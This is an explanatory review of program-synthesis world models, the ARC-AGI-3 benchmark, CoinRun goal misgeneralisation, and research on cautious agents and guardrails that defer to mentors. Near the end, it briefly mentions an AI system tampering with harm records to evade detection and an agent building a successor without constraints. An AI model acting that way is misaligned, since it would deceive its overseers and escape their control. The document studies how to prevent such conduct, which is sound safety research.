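Early systems made the search easier by restricting the programming language. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum represented handwritten characters as small programs that produce pen strokes. Their method, Bayesian program learning, could learn a new character from a single example. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues applied a similar idea to simple video games. Their agent described each game in a language for specifying objects and collisions, then used the description to explore and plan.

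A special-purpose language is a strong inductive bias, and an agent cannot learn a rule that its language cannot express. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems using such languages did well on benchmarks designed together with those languages.

Large language models can propose plausible programs directly, which made it practical to write world models in general-purpose languages such as Python. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes writing the code, which the language model does, from making predictions, which the code does on its own. Anyone can therefore rerun the code and get the same result.

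### WorldCoder: repairing one program

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a game's rules as two Python functions. One predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the other predicts the reward for a given goal. Each state is a list of objects with names and positions, so the agent doesn't have to interpret images.

The agent starts by exploring at random. After at least ten actions, GPT-4 is given a random sample of the recorded steps and proposes a program. The system runs the program on every recorded step. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the program and some of its failures and tries to repair it. When several programs are faulty, the system favours those that explain more of the data and have been repaired fewer times. A planner then uses the program to choose actions, except for the 5% of the time when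 the agent acts at random. Any new wrong prediction starts another round of repairs.

The program must fit the data and also imply that some sequence of actions leads to a reward, a condition that Tang and colleagues call optimism. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never received a reward, GPT-4 might write a program that gives a reward for touching the key. The agent then goes to the key, which brings it closer to opening the door even if the guess is wrong.

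Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect planner needs at most $D(K+1)$ actions to reach the goal. $D$ is the largest number of moves needed to get from any state to any other. $K$ measures how flexible the class of programs is: it is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some program in the class explains all the others but gets that one wrong. $K$ would be 19 for the class of all functions in the modulo-19 example and 3 for the straight lines. With $D=20$ and $K=15$, the limit is 320 actions. The proof assumes that the class contains the true rules, that those rules involve no chance, and that every mistake can be undone.

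In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its model from the first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder's program also worked in levels with more boxes than WorldCoder had encountered, although the planner could not solve levels with five or more. Writing the program took about 400,000 tokens and cost about $15, and the agent could then play without calling GPT-4 again.

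Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data almost certainly included text about Sokoban. But when they used GPT-4 to choose each move directly, it solved only about 15% of basic levels, so prior knowledge of the game was not enough to play it well. They also added a pair of teleporters that stop working while a box blocks one of them. WorldCoder learned this unusual rule and used the teleporters to finish levels faster.

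In a series of small grid games, the agent edited its old program instead of starting again. It needed new experience to learn how keys and doors worked when they appeared, but could adapt without any when only the goal changed, from reaching a square to opening a door. Without transfer from earlier games, it could solve the harder ones only with the optimism condition.

### PoE-World: many small programs

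Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that a single program for a complicated environment is too hard to find, so PoE-World combines hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. For example, one expert might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

A language model writes these experts from short stretches of play. Each is an ordinary program without randomness. The system turns its output into a probability distribution, with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability elsewhere. If an expert makes no prediction about some feature, such as an object's velocity, its distribution for that feature is uniform. The probability that feature $f$ takes the value $v$ is then

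$$P(f=v)=\frac{1}{Z_f}\prod_i p_i(f=v)^{\theta_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution from expert $i$, $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $Z_f$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the player's velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. The expert for the left key gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an expert for walls gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, the combined probabilities are about 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01, so the player will probably stop at the wall. The skull expert's distribution is uniform here, so it doesn't change the result. Multiplying the distributions combines experts on different parts of the game, whereas in a Bayesian mixture each hypothesis has to explain everything and competes with the others.

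The system chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable, then deletes experts with very low weights. It repeats this when new observations arrive. A bad expert can therefore lose its influence without anyone repairing it.

The researchers tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. The researchers also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map and more enemies and ladders. They gave PoE-World no demonstrations of either.

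| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PPO is a standard form of deep reinforcement learning. The Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponents', so PoE-World still lost clearly, though by less than the other methods given little experience. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score above zero means the agent collected a key, which only PoE-World did. Its scores of 100 overstate its reliability, since in a separate count its plans worked in five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on the altered version.

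PoE-World also did better than WorldCoder on random frames from the altered Montezuma's Revenge, predicting 83% of the features of moving objects correctly, compared with 65%. But it predicted the whole next frame correctly only 43% of the time. To make the model usable for planning, the system also learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Without them, successful plans fell to two of nine in both versions, although next-frame accuracy hardly changed. Average accuracy therefore may not reflect the errors that matter most for a long plan.

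PoE-World relies on a separate object detector to list the objects on the screen, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust the detector by hand for each game. The system can handle a rearranged game with little experience, but a person still has to prepare it for a completely new one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents on games that are new to them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, which gradually introduce new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

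ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. The foundation uses one private set, called semi-private, to test commercial models. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To check that two games were distinct, it asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game can be solved by its own 1,000-character program, and a single 1,000-character program can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This test is a practical way of measuring how much one environment shortens the description of another.

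The foundation says people can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. Not everyone could solve every game, and OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the benchmark's scoring measure.

That measure compares actions instead of counting only wins. If a strong human tester needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for the level is

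$$S=\min\Bigl(1.15,\;\bigl(\tfrac ha\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an agent finishes the first two of five levels as fast as the human, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. Its score is $(1+2+0.75+1)/15$, or about 32%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on easy levels does not make up for failing hard ones.

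### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. Claude Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had finished before.

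On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's actions back to the game and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores below for different amounts of reasoning. The costs are totals, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

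| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

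The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compresses long histories instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how these features affected GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 42 frames at one character per cell. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3%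 to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support it.

Suppose a learner in the grid game concludes from the first three moves that Copy and Push both fit, but writes down only "the block copies the player". When Copy fails, it can switch to Push immediately if it remembers its reasoning. If it has only the note, it must search for a new rule, perhaps without access to the moves that suggested the first one. Astra's extra 37 points therefore seem to come mainly from keeping what it had already worked out.

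The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to how people use Astra in practice. Mixing them exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected earlier TNW coverage that had compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. On the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for less than two months.

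### How the systems succeed

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

Astra's visible notes look much like programs. It invented a shorthand for object positions, the effects of controls and planned sequences of moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another harness, which let it run code, it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

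Notes like these do not prove that the programs caused the success. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with a harness that makes a language model write its world model as code. Before the language model relies on a program, the harness can replay the whole history and report every wrong prediction. The language model can then search for a plan inside the program. As the harness carries out the plan, it compares each prediction with the result and stops at the first error.

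They removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| Prose description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against the whole history | 62.3% |
| No planning tool | 59.2% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

Writing the model as code therefore helped, but less than stopping when a prediction failed. In one game, the version without this check treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. In another game, the version without the history check improved its predictions for the current level but got worse on earlier levels, and the share of past moves it could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

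Across the 25 public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. ARC Prize does not count results on public games, because people can design a harness around them. Such a harness can transfer badly. In ARC Prize's early tests, one raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize (2026) also describes a competition entrant who found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores, and whose best run had all the extra machinery switched off.

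*DiG-bench* (2026) provides some further evidence in favour of Schema. It is a collection of text games with hidden rules, some of which let the player test examples before answering questions. On its 21 public games, Astra at medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it, and lost 34 lives instead of 96. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it, so Schema helped less when the model reasoned more.

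ARC-AGI-3 also tests only a limited kind of unfamiliarity. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules, no randomness and definite goals, and does not consider Astra's score proof of general intelligence. Astra's training may also have raised its score. ARC Prize believes that leading models had effectively practised for its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. It found that Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's standard colour codes in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention them. The public ARC-AGI-3 games had been available for more than five months when Astra came out. The private games differ from them, so Astra's score is unlikely to come from memorised answers, but practice on similar games is harder to rule out.

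### Where the inductive bias sits

These systems make little direct use of program length. WorldCoder requires a program that fits the data and is optimistic, and Schema requires one that reproduces the history, but neither penalizes length. PoE-World deletes experts with low weights, but its model of Montezuma's Revenge still had more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. The shorter program was clearly worse. It wrongly predicted that the player could fly around the map and fire bullets.

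A strict score of fit plus length might still have favored the shorter program. If a line of Python takes roughly 100 bits, 3,900 extra lines add about 390,000 bits. PoE-World learned from at most about 4,000 frames, so the longer program would have to reduce log loss by nearly 100 bits per frame to make up for its length. That seems like a lot for a game with a few moving objects.

The language model supplies a different prior. Suppose it proposes program $p$ with probability $q(p)$, and the system keeps drawing proposals until one fits all the data. The chance that it ends with $p$, if $p$ fits, is

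$$\frac{q(p)}{\sum_{p'\text{ fits}}q(p')}.$$

For programs without randomness, this is exactly the Bayesian posterior with $q$ as the prior. If the language model was trained on text about many games with pushable boxes, it might propose Push 30% of the time and Copy 3% of the time. The system would then choose Push with probability 10/11, whereas the length prior favoured Copy by 64 to 1. Repairing old programs makes the real process more complicated, but the language model's tendencies still strongly influence which fitting program the system finds first.

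One can describe this as a preference for programs that are short in the language model's own encoding, where Push takes 1.7 bits and Copy takes 5.1. Ebtekar and colleagues would say that Push is more accessible to this learner. This preference helps a lot in games that resemble what people have written about. In an environment with rules that people rarely describe, the right program might be short in Python but very unlikely to appear among the model's proposals.

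The harness adds some bias of its own. PoE-World assumes that the features of objects vary independently, given the history, and Schema's exact check suits games without randomness. How the harness presents the game matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, but it finished every level of five similar games that *DiG-bench* presents as short strings of text. These games were not exact copies, and finishing a level is easier than finishing it efficiently. Still, a text version already divides the scene into objects, which is part of finding the rules.

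Better memory, by contrast, gives the learner more evidence but doesn't necessarily change which of two equally good explanations it favors. Scores on finished games don't measure that preference, since a wrong first guess may add only a few moves. The inductive-bias probe described earlier would test for it more directly. WorldCoder plans with a single program at a time, so after three presses of the right key it might have either Copy or Push, with no estimate of how likely the other is. If that program were wrong, the error would show up only when a plan failed.

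## CoinRun, and learners that keep more than one hypothesis

An agent that plans with a wrong model of a game can notice the error when a plan fails, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal may not, because its plans can work as intended. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles, some moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

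### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, until it reliably reached the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

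An agent that ignores the coin will still often touch it by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have collected it more often only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their own agent missed it slightly less often.

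The network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In a test on 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, so the same training led them to generalize incorrectly in different ways.

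### Why the data could not settle the goal

In every training level, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same reward at the same moment. As with $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the modulo-19 example, no amount of such data changes the ratio of their weights. So no method of inference, including Solomonoff induction, could have told the two goals apart, and the choice between them depended entirely on inductive bias.

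Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how arbitrary that bias can look. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training rewards were consistent with either goal.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and randomising more levels helped further. An ideal Bayesian with only these two hypotheses would need only one such level, because a reward in the middle of a level rules out "reach the right-hand end". A neural network instead learns from average reward, and one that ignores the coin in 2% of levels loses at most 2% of the reward available.

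The extra levels do not have to cover every case. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could then find coins anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze with cheese in one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

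Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to make better use of rare levels. Suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 0.1% of training levels, and the largest possible reward per level is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 reward per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. In their method, an adversary instead looks for the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's reward. When the cheese is elsewhere, this gap can be close to 1.

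The guarantee follows almost directly. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has no regret in any level. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average, however often each level occurs in use.

The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. Agents trained on random levels misgeneralised until levels that separated the goals made up about 10% of training in two of the games and 1% in the third. The best adversary could edit levels and had access to the highest possible score in each. Agents trained with it remained robust at every nonzero share of goal-separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But when the adversary had to estimate the highest score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance.

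This method improves the learner's evidence, not how the learner draws conclusions from it. If no training level separated the goals, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create a level that did. It also needs correct rewards in the unusual levels, which designers may not have thought about.

Another agent, called ACE, kept learning in the test levels without receiving any rewards there. According to *CoinRun*, it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that the coin and the end of the level are in different places, but not which one to pursue, so ACE's preference for the coin must have come from somewhere else.

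### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A learner that kept both goals would not always have to choose between them. Since the coin ends the level, it could go to the right-hand end first and then return for the coin, if the level allows this. If no plan achieved both goals, it could ask a person. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues included a version of this problem in a research agenda as "inductive ambiguity identification", in which the learner should notice when its training data leave an answer open and tell a person.

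For the modulo-19 function, a learner that considers only straight lines has one candidate left after the observations at 4, 8 and 11, so it predicts 0 at input 0 without requesting the correct output. A learner that considers polynomials up to degree three has nineteen candidates left, each with a different output at 0, so requesting the correct output there eliminates all but one. A learner that considers every function has to request the correct output at every input. Disagreement among candidates is therefore useful only if the hypothesis class is large enough to contain the truth and the learner can ignore most of the contrived alternatives.

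*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested a simpler signal in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin always at the end of the level, and it could call on an expert trained with randomly placed coins. It asked for help when the probability of its preferred move fell below a threshold based on its behaviour in training. Asking for help always worked better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. However, the agent often asked only after making a mistake, probably because it measured its uncertainty about the next move and not about the goal. An agent that has learned to move right can be very confident as it passes the coin.

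Comparing several trained networks might not solve this either. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they repeated the training with different random seeds, so the agents in an ensemble would probably all run past the coin. Disagreement between them could reveal the ambiguity only if at least one had learned that the coin was the goal.

### The worst plausible theory

Disagreement matters most when one hypothesis predicts harm. Suppose a robot is considering an action, and three theories fit its data so far:

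| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior divided by the total down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The Bayesian average risk is $0.6\times0+0.3\times0.01+0.1\times0.9=0.093$, or 9.3%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 10% would allow this one, although the risk is 90% if C is true. A rule that uses the highest risk under any plausible theory would put the risk at 90% and block the action.

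The average is calculated correctly, and if the posteriors are reliable, about 9.3% of such actions will cause harm. But the posteriors depend on the prior, and in a case like CoinRun the data never correct it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound that depends less on the prior.

They first define which theories count as plausible. The learner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The last column of the table shows this fraction for each theory. The learner keeps all three theories when $\alpha=0.05$ but drops C when $\alpha=0.2$, which lowers the estimated risk from 0.9 to 0.01.

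Let $i^*$ be the true theory, $P(i^*)$ its prior weight and $I_t^\alpha$ the set of plausible theories at time $t$. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every action $x$,

$$P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D_t)\le\max_{i\in I_t^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,i,D_t),$$

where $H=1$ means that harm occurs and $D_t$ is the data so far. The list of theories can be infinite, as long as they can be numbered. The truth must be on the list with a positive prior, and the learner must know the exact posteriors. The observations do not have to be independent, and the environment may change over time, as long as the true theory describes the change.

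The proof of the bound depends on how far the true theory's posterior can fall. When that theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior does not rise on average. It therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying a stake by ten. Likewise, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that far, the posterior always stays above $\alpha$. Since the posteriors add up to one, the true theory then always passes the plausibility test, and the maximum includes its estimate of harm.

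If the three theories started with equal weights, setting $\alpha=0.05$ gives a guarantee of 85%. A guarantee of 99% requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.0033, so the learner has to consider theories that are much less probable.

A simpler rule works for independent observations from an unchanging source. The learner multiplies each theory's posterior by that theory's estimate of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses its estimate. The products here are 0, 0.003 and 0.09, so this rule also picks C and gives 0.9. The theorem guarantees that the rule works once there is enough data, but does not specify the amount.

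Some theories will continue to fit the data equally well, as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did in CoinRun's training levels. Bengio and colleagues compare "harm has occurred" with "the record shows that harm has occurred". These theories make the same predictions until the recording process fails, perhaps because an AI system has tampered with it. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, a guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering without having to determine which theory is right.

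None of this helps if the learner's hypotheses don't include the true one. If they all assign zero risk to an action, so does the most pessimistic one, whatever the true risk is.

### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The reward from each arm depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so the learner had 1,024 theories to consider. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns.

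When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the Bayesian average, sometimes a little better or a little worse. A 99% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00001, so the agent could probably do almost nothing at the settings with a strong guarantee.

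Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. If every action has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is about 93%. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore scores an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole run, which is the product of its chances at each step. A 99.9% chance at each step leaves only a 37% chance after 1,000 steps. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as a mentor it can ask for help.

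### Scientist AI

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over a rich set of theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and rejecting the action if that chance is too high.

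Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a design in more detail. They would train a network to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", so the network would treat what people write as evidence to explain instead of behaviour to imitate. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

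They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The main one is that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, because one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The other is that training does not favour them, since it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. These assumptions seem reasonable, but the paper has no working system to test them on. It lists requirements for preparing the data but does not give a complete method.

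The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It measures danger by the exact posterior, which may be wrong about the world. Earlier experiments with Bayesian neural networks showed that even a very careful approximation of a posterior can predict badly when the prior is unsuitable.

In the example with three theories, a perfectly trained predictor would give the average, 0.093. The proposed guardrail compares the odds of harm from acting and from abstaining. If abstaining has a 1% risk, acting raises the odds about tenfold, and someone still has to decide whether that is too much. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests using a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. The system would deploy, abstain or defer according to the upper end of the range. If the range came from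 the three theories, its upper end would be 0.9, as under the worst-case rule.

### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

A guardrail only blocks actions, and an agent also has to find good ones. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. It takes its most probable models of the environment until their combined posterior exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, then picks the plan with the best expected reward in the worst of those models:

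$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of plan $\pi$ in model $\nu$. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent would consider all three theories in the table, and with $\beta=0.85$ only A and B.

Such an agent explores very little, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that people trust. It does this when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the pessimistic plan, or when every plan would earn no reward in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands over control approaches zero.

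They also prove that the agent will probably not be the first to cause an event $E$, even if nobody has told it what $E$ is. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\mu_E$ an environment that is identical until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. If their prior weights are $w(\mu)$ and $c_E\,w(\mu)$, then the probability that the agent never causes $E$ before it has happened is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

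Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish $\mu$ from $\mu_E$, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ remains among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the mentor. An environment like $\mu_E$ kept the agent with a dogmatic prior from trying its second button, but here the same caution is useful because the mentor can try things that the agent will not.

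The theorem assumes that the agent's models include $\mu$ and every such variation, up to some limit on computing time and memory. It can also require extreme pessimism. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that together hold all but a ten-millionth of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the weight of the true environment. They do not offer a practical algorithm for a capable agent of this kind.

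### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from an agent that uses ordinary Bayesian averages. All its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. If the agent believes that a plan has a probability $p$ of leading to $-L$ forever, the plan's value is at most

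$$1-(L+1)p.$$

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan is −1 or less. With $L=1{,}999$, a one-in-a-thousand probability of receiving $-L$ forever is enough. If the harm in the earlier example meant $-L$ forever, the average risk of 0.093 would give the action a value of at most −185. A large enough possible loss therefore makes averaging almost as cautious as the worst-case rule.

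After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that familiar behaviour is safe. But in a new kind of situation, the universal prior gives noticeable weight to programs in which everything changes at that moment, if a short program can identify the moment. The first CoinRun level with the coin in a different place would be an example. With a large enough $L$, an ideal agent of this kind would call its mentor there instead of running past the coin.

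Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant, the agent's own planning never causes $E$ before a mentor has caused it. More generally, the agent can cause the $n$th occurrence only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ is greater than $L\,2^{-K(E)-C}$. If the latter is 1,000, for example, the agent cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. This bound does not depend on the complexity of the environment, unlike Cohen and Hutter's.

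They also give a rate for the agent's performance, which the earlier work did not. Up to step $T$, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any positive $\epsilon$. But the agent may depend on its mentors for a very long time. Besides calling them for safety, it follows a random mentor for a while at random moments to learn. If it values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, then under the theorem's settings these learning periods take up about 70% of the steps around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

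Calls for safety could also be frequent. With the same discount, $L=1{,}999$ and a prior weight of one in a million for the true environment, the theorem allows about 2.8 million such calls in total, on average. The actual number may be much smaller, but this limit grows in proportion to $L$. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the $L$ required to guard against it. For a 100-bit event, $L$ would have to be about $10^{30}$, even if $C$ were zero.

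The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations and experiments to future work. They also warn that it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The guarantee assumes that no mentor ever causes the harmful event, and it applies to good events too. If $L$ is large enough to rule out a disaster with a 100-bit description, the agent also cannot be the first to make a discovery that a 100-bit program can recognise.
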